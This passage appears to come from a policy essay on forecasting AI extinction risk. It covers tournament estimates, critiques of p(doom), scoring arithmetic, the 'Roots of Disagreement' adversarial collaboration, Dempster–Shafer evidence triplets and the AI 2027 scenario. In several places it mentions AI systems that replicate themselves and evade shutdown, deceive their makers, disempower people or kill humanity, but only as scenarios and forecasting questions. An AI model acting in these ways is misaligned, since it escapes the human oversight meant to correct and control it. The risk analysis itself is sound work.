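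The superforecasters' slow timelines explain only part of their low estimate of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with the same assumption, the experts' estimate was six times as high. A later study of concerned and sceptical forecasters examined the reasons for this gap.

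The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Officials can't yet use the short-run results to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

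### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and even a country leaving the eurozone resembles earlier negotiation failures or currency changes. People have tried to compare extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, but they think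 extinction from AI is too unlike anything on record.

Even thousands of past cases might not be enough to estimate the probability of extinction. Titotal takes data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to the death of the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the largest attack on record killed many orders of magnitude fewer people than extinction would, and a slight deviation from the pattern could change the estimate a thousandfold.

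Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur and how large one must be to destroy agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI technology and its regulation will develop.

Forecasters can point to their track records to support their estimates. But Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe someone's prediction of an alien landing just because that person was good at forecasting elections. They also argue that an ordinary track record can hide a tendency to overestimate rare events.

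They give several reasons to expect overestimates in particular. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. Scoring rules may add to the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Reporting the average, about 1%, gives her the best expected score, even though she thinks the risk is probably a hundred times lower. But this last objection is weak for policy, because the cost-loss rule uses the average.

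Their central objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people can do should be able to explain why without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden companies and researchers who may see no danger, and telling them that experts put the risk of extinction at 3% does not give them a reason for the ban. Grabo made a similar point about Kennedy and the Cuban missiles.

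### Could a track record expose a bad forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about track records with a calculation. They compare two forecasters, F and G, on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and reports the true probability, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing the better record under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect that G overstates probabilities below 1%.

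These enormous figures depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. F might then get a worse score only because F's questions were harder to predict, and the effect of this luck is much larger than the tiny difference in skill. In most tournaments, people answer the same questions, so much of the luck cancels out.

To calculate the answer for that case, call G's floor ε and a question's true probability p. The forecasts differ only when p is below ε. Under the Brier score, F's average advantage on such a question is (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, including those where F and G agree, this is

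∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3

The advantage also varies from question to question. Most of the variation comes from the few occasions when an unlikely event happens and G, who gave it a higher probability, beats F by about 2(ε − p). The variance is therefore approximately

∫₀^ε p × 4(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

F has roughly a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions when the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error:

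ε³/3 = 1.645 × √(ε⁴/3N)

Solving for N gives

N = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 8/ε²

With a floor of 1%, N is about 80,000, less than a ten-millionth of the original figure. The same approach gives about 11/ε² for the logarithmic score, or roughly 110,000 questions.

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and nobody is going to answer 80,000, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion holds for ordinary tournaments. But about 99% of those 80,000 questions are about events with true probabilities above 1%, where F and G give identical answers. A tournament that asked only about events with probabilities below 1% would need about 800 questions, which is a lot but not impossible.

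Larger errors would show up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. So if none did, that would be fairly good evidence that the estimates were too high.

This doesn't show that estimates of extinction from AI are reliable. Most of the 800 questions would have to be about things like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and a forecaster who was good at those might still be bad at forecasting AI. This is a much stronger objection than the one based on the trillion figure.

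### Replies to the critics

Grace agrees that researchers' guesses are unreliable and that nobody should act on the exact figures. But she argues that governments have to guess, because every decision to rush or restrain a technology already relies on a guess about the future. A government that refuses to pay $5 billion for a pause that would avert a $100 billion loss is acting as if the loss were less than 5% likely. Unless the government states that estimate, nobody can question whether it is reasonable.

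Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts about existential risk themselves. They write, without giving a number, that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They also write that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies that they would call a chance of up to about 0.015% optimistic.

They would prefer governments to choose policies that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Officials can adopt such policies, where they exist, without settling the argument about probability. But a policy can fail this test and still be sensible, just as buying a fire extinguisher is sensible even though it is useless if there is never a fire. One reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help on balance if the risk is high, and added that if nobody can be confident either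 way, leaving AI unrestricted isn't clearly the right choice.

The reader has a good point. An official who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 4% should act as if it were about 2%, using the same averaging that Friedman and Zeckhauser recommended for the bin Laden estimates. Uncertainty alone doesn't move that figure towards zero. However, a single high estimate can easily pull an average upwards. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 99%, the average is about 1%, nearly all of it from one person. An official who averages estimates has to decide whose to include, so the critics' warnings about who becomes an AI researcher or joins the safety community matter a great deal.

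Another argument for numbers is that they make forecasters accountable. We know how badly the Olympiad result surprised the superforecasters only because they had given it a 2.3% chance. If they had called it "very unlikely", they could have said afterwards that they had never ruled it out. But this argument is much stronger for AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, than for extinction. If humanity survives, extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38% will score almost equally well.

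None of these replies fully answers the objection about legitimacy. Arguably, the government also owes an explanation to people it leaves exposed to a danger they never agreed to, so the burden of proof isn't only on those who want restrictions. But a number alone is not an explanation, either for them or for the people who would be restricted. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only totals. That rule is sensible for an official about to impose large burdens on other people, but it is too harsh on Grace's survey, which was useful evidence against the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

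### How people read the numbers

When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this bewildered experts. They use the episode to argue that quantification fails even as a signal, because experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Khan's remark makes more sense if she was comparing herself with other people who give a p(doom). Her 15% looks optimistic next to the Harvard audience's 50%, but much less so next to the roughly 17% risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette. The US intelligence scale would not have helped, because 15% falls under "very unlikely". One remark by one official is weak evidence about policymakers in general, but it suggests that analysts should give officials something familiar to compare a probability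 with.

News coverage can also omit how a study defined the outcome it estimated. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts in the MIT study put the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would acquire the means to make dangerous weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". In the study, financial damage of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. An official who read only the news story could not have known that the 20% might include catastrophes with no deaths.

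How a question is asked can have an even larger effect. In a survey that titotal quotes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 US college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

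The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. Percentages may have drawn people towards numbers above 1%, while the lightning example may have drawn them towards tiny ones. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views already, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

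Members of the public produced these estimates, whereas officials usually receive estimates from others. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested how officials respond to numbers, but for national security decisions, not extinction from AI. Until someone tests officials on risks this small, a minister who receives a percentage could at least ask the forecaster to give the estimate again as "one in how many". If the two answers don't match, she will know that the forecaster doesn't have a settled view.

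## The 250-fold disagreement over AI risk and the search for deciding evidence

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the 2022 tournament, and nobody can check their forecasts of extinction for decades. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked what they could observe by 2030 that would change their minds. If both sides accepted the same indicators, a government could watch for them without first deciding whose probability to believe.

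### Two months of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

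All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median initial forecast was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants, 250 times as high. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the ratio doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

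The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions on which those views might differ. The sceptics did extra reading and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

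After eight weeks the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had said. Opponents in other fields often keep their views too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who took part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, while 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

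The superforecasters had probably heard the best arguments for worrying about AI, though some readers of the tournament results had suspected otherwise. At the end of the project, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and each described its opponents' case largely as the opponents did. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a row, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants thought that people would survive alongside far more capable machines only if many things went right, and that nobody knew how to give such machines safe goals.

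### How much an answer is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that could help settle the disagreement, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes", and then the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used those two figures and the participant's original forecast to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no.

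They illustrate the method with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%, and she thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

To value the question, the researchers compare Alice's uncertainty now with her average uncertainty once she knows the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

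H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of the question to Alice is

H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

The answer should also improve her logarithmic score by this much on average. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty and be worth 0.2173, so the question is worth about 2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues report most of their results as percentages like this one. This makes the comparison between the groups fair, because a sceptic who is already 99.9% sure of the outcome has very little uncertainty to remove.

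A question can be more useful than its percentage suggests. Suppose a precaution costs a quarter of the loss it would avert, so it is worth taking only if the probability of that loss is above 25%. Alice should take it if AI proves able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and not otherwise. The answer to that question determines her decision, even though the question scores only 2%.

### What each side wanted to know

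Here are some of the results, as medians for each group:

| Question (resolving by 2030) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) say their estimate of the risk has halved? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers formally declare war on each other and fight for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
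| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% |
| Will the US government require tests of AI systems before deployment? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is sensible, since those people would presumably have seen convincing evidence, but it doesn't help a government much. An official who watched for a rise in superforecasters' estimates would be using one probability as an indicator for another, and wouldn't know what had caused the rise.

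The zeros are useful too. The typical participant on either side would learn nothing about the risk from 4% economic growth in the United States, although commentators often treat growth as a sign of how fast AI is becoming powerful. Poor wording may explain some of the other zeros. A question about whether researchers would publish four examples of AI systems seeking power or resources as a step towards other goals scored zero partly because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

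These are medians, and individuals varied. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question for them individually was worth 5% (concerned) or nearly 10% (sceptics) of the maximum. The sample was also too small to rank most of the questions reliably against one another.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

A question can matter to both sides without bringing their views closer together. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each question's answer should reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. They did this for all 121 possible pairs, and the METR question scored highest.

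They work through the example of a sceptic and a concerned participant to whom they give the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR makes the finding, Yael's forecast will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will barely move, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If METR doesn't make it by the end of 2030, Yael's will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap is then

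0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best question the researchers found should narrow the gap by about one percentage point. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is about 5%. Nearly all of it would come from the concerned group lowering its risk estimates if the event in the question did not occur.

Even that one point depends on using the midpoint of Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely the finding is. On Yael's own figures, her average future forecast is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which equals her starting forecast, as the consistency rule from the bin Laden case requires. The rule limits the sceptics even more tightly, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%.

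A much better question is possible in principle. Two people could agree that catastrophe would be very likely if some event happened and very unlikely if it didn't, but disagree about whether it would happen. Learning the answer would then remove almost all of their disagreement. Eight weeks of searching produced no such question about events before 2030, which is fairly good evidence that the two groups' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years.

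The median participant in each group was about 90% sure that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

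### Can experts name indicators that matter?

Sceptics and concerned forecasters respond differently to the same METR finding. If METR makes the finding, the median forecast among sceptics rises from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median among concerned forecasters stays at 25%, a ratio of about 1. These ratios are rough, because a median can hide movements in both directions (Yael's forecasts imply a ratio of about 1.5). Still, a minister who asked both groups how diagnostic the indicator is would get very different answers.

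Some concerned participants even said the finding would reassure them, because it would show that testers could detect dangerous abilities in time and might push governments to act. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Participants were similarly split over whether a year of 15% growth in the world economy would make catastrophe more or less likely. If an indicator list doesn't explain why each item is on it, two well-informed readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

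People may not know how new evidence would change their forecasts. Concerned participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than their forecast without any such events. They also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their views, yet several lowered their forecasts because of policy attention in the spring of 2023. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

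Indicators can still be useful. The finding described in the METR question would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, enough to justify any precaution that costs between 0.1% and 1% of the loss it would avert. The question scores badly mainly because sceptics give that finding only a 1% chance, but warning systems are meant to catch unlikely events. The researchers call such events "red flags" and list them separately.

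Warning systems also combine many indicators, whereas participants considered these questions one at a time. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a sceptic's probability from 0.1% to about 50%. Even if real findings overlapped, their combined effect could be much larger than that of any single finding.

### Conditional trees

The institute also tested whether careful interviews could produce better indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so an expert might name an event for 2030, suppose it had happened, and then say what to look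 for by 2050. This produces a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each would change their own forecasts. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

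This is encouraging, but the popular questions were a weak standard to beat. People forecast them because the events are interesting, and nobody had chosen them as signs of extinction risk. The best of them was worth just 0.28% of the maximum. It would be more useful to know whether the questions from the interviews beat a list that a few specialists could write in an afternoon, since interviewing 24 people and drafting 75 questions takes a lot of work.

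The top question from the interviews, worth 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response by 2050. Such an event would be informative, but it would come too late to serve as a warning to governments. The second, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would disempower many people through administrative decisions by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. This would come earlier and be easy to observe, but it would still be a serious harm. Superforecasters gave high scores to concrete harms like these, while the experts cared more about AI's abilities and whether developers had managed to align it. Officials who wait for evidence that will convince the sceptics may therefore not get it until people have been hurt.

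The trees can also help people find where they disagree. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a problem, putting in your own probabilities and seeing the result. Anyone can try this with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which invites the public to forecast four of the most informative indicators and the chance of near-extinction given each one.

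### Asking about the evidence as well as the odds

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks part of the 250-fold gap may come from the question itself. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that a single probability mixes randomness, such as which side of a die lands face up, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Ignorance is the larger problem for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly notes that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers that go into them.

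Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are at least three reasonable questions to ask about the next roll:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |
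| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |

Lohn calls the first answer Belief and the second Plausibility. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. An analyst can record them in a triplet, [C, N, I], whose values add up to 1. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

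This lets someone have little evidence for a claim without having much against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable, in which case the accusation is not evidence of either guilt or innocence.

Lohn wants policymakers to go on asking for probabilities and to add two questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? He shows why the answers might matter by inventing a triplet for each of the institute's two groups:

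| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet [C, N, I] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability, as C/(C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Probability, splitting ignorance equally | 25% | 50% |

The first four rows come from Lohn or follow directly from his figures. In his example, both groups have the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. So a minister would learn more from asking the sceptics why they felt safe than from asking the concerned group why they were worried.

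Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and the real groups probably weren't like that. He notes that the concerned participants cited more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones as evidence for catastrophe, while the sceptics cited how slowly the world usually changes as evidence against it. Their Beliefs probably differed too.

### Where the probability comes from

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by ignoring I and dividing C by C + N. This assumes that the unknown evidence resembles the known evidence, which is reasonable enough when you have seen half of a die. But for another of his examples, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula gives 25% based on less than half a percent of the relevant evidence. If the expert moved just 0.001 from N to C, the probability would double to 50%.

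Another approach is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, rather than 25%. Equal splitting reduces the 250-fold disagreement between the two groups in the table to a twofold one, without anyone changing their view of the evidence. It isn't obviously better, since it would assign 50% to any disaster nobody knew anything about.

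So the probability depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the unknown. The analyst can't derive that assumption, a prior in Bayesian terms, from the triplet, but an official still needs one if she has to choose. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 5%. The concerned group's Belief of 0.05% is far below that threshold and its Plausibility of 99.85% is far above it, so she can't decide from these two figures alone. She could do so only if both were on the same side of the threshold.

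### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and neither admits to any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

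Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which might reasonably puzzle a minister. The rule treats the experts as independent sources and, when neither admits any ignorance, gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. Both estimates are below 50%, so each counts as separate evidence that lowers the combined probability. If both experts had started from 1%, their estimates would instead count as evidence that raises it, and Bayes' rule would give about 81%. If they had simply read the same research, Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, which works rather like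 an average and gives about 17%. AI experts mostly do read the same research, so 17% is probably the best of these answers.

How the remainder is treated matters just as much. If the experts' other 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence of safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Either rule then gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. This is a good argument for asking Lohn's extra questions, because a reader can't tell from "15%" alone whether the expert means the other 85% as ignorance or as evidence of safety.

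Dempster's rule can also give bizarre results when experts are too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Each doctor rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting diagnoses and gives the tumour a probability of 100%.

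The paradox depends on both doctors claiming to be infallible. If the analyst treats each as 90% reliable and counts the rest as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 47% to meningitis, 47% to concussion and 1% to a tumour, which is much more sensible. But experts on AI sometimes make extreme claims. If one researcher says 99%, another says exactly zero, and neither admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule returns zero, so the second estimate completely overrides the first. Yager's rule returns 99% ignorance, so the minister can at least see that something is wrong.

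### Would the extra questions help an official?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, criticised these methods in 1990. He argued that they handle "if–then" statements badly. This would particularly affect conditional warnings. He also argued that people who update their beliefs this way can end up with figures that are no basis for rational decisions. Pearl did accept that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and Lohn quotes this in their favour. Lohn also cites his warning that the two figures are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, although most readers would probably take them that way.

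Lohn sees the familiarity of the words "belief" and "plausibility" as an advantage. The experiments on "likely" and "unlikely" suggest it is a disadvantage, since readers tended to keep their own meanings even when an official definition was one click away. "The Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.85%" means only that there is almost no evidence against a catastrophe, but it sounds like a prediction of one. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to report a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead governments to act more aggressively, but such numbers would be a poor reason to act if they came mostly from ignorance.

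He acknowledges that experts who are asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and he thinks policymakers should be as sceptical of these figures as of probabilities. The figures might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with. But they might be more accurate if, as can happen with witnesses in court, it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right.

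A minister can get most of the benefit without the arithmetic by asking each side to describe its evidence in words. The concerned group in the institute's study could have told her that its 25% was based on theoretical arguments and the history of other species, and the sceptics that their 0.1% was based on how slowly things usually change and how hard it would be to kill everyone. She would then have known what each side had and had not observed. She could also have asked, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommended for the bin Laden estimates, whether either side expected to learn anything soon that would change its answer.

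## AI scenarios for government planning

A minister who can't choose between the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can still ask what her government would do if AI became dangerous. Officials can plan for a scenario without first agreeing on how likely it is. But someone has to choose the scenarios and decide how much to spend on each, which is hard without any probabilities.

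### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published a story called *AI 2027*. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over much of its coding and then its research, while the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects to catch up. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

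Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Working through events in this way is an advantage of scenarios, because a writer who has to say what happens next can't skip the awkward steps, such as how the president would find out that an AI system was deceiving its makers.

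Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the story, and few forecasts reach an official that senior. The month after it came out, an interviewer asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The story may have helped bring the question to his attention, but there is little sign that it changed American policy.

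The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused confusion. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the year the authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

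When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Lifland's moved partly because the team corrected its forecasting model. The Guardian and other newspapers compared the new medians with the original most likely year instead of the original medians, which exaggerated the change. A minister who saw only the headlines could have concluded that the forecasters had once been sure of 2027 and had now backed down.

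The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also grades their story against events, and estimates that AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. The group think the section on coding in early 2026 was accurate, and that the story was about right to put the best Chinese systems six months behind. But they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, and they say their biggest error was about the public's attention to AI. They calculate that at 75% of the story's pace, an AI company would reach an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

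This is a good record for a scenario that gives dates, and few forecasters grade themselves so openly. But the predictions that did well were mostly about how fast AI would improve. Someone who expected equally fast progress and a safe outcome would have made the same predictions, so their accuracy gives officials almost no reason to believe the scenario's ending, in which AI kills people in 2030.

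### How detail misleads

Added detail can quickly lower a story's probability. If a story like *AI 2027* contains ten developments and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more believable because its causes and motives fit together better.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda in a way that made her sound like a feminist. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

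Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman split 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In another experiment, people gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

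Each analyst at the conference saw only one version, and officials usually see only one too. A minister who reads about an AI system copying itself to rented servers abroad probably won't also receive an estimate for loss of control by any route. She could ask for one, and if it is lower than the estimate for the specific scenario, at least one of the two is wrong.

The experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong, though. The analysts who considered only the suspension may have underestimated its probability because they didn't think of a reason for it. Mentioning Poland gave the other group a reason. A scenario can therefore correct a failure of imagination as well as create false confidence. A vivid scenario might have helped the officials before Pearl Harbor who wanted clearer evidence.

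The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, though it is part of the first. When asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made this error. An analyst could use this format for AI scenarios by asking, "Out of 100 futures in which AI progress continues at its present pace, in how many does this happen?"

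### The evidence dilemma and the OECD scenarios

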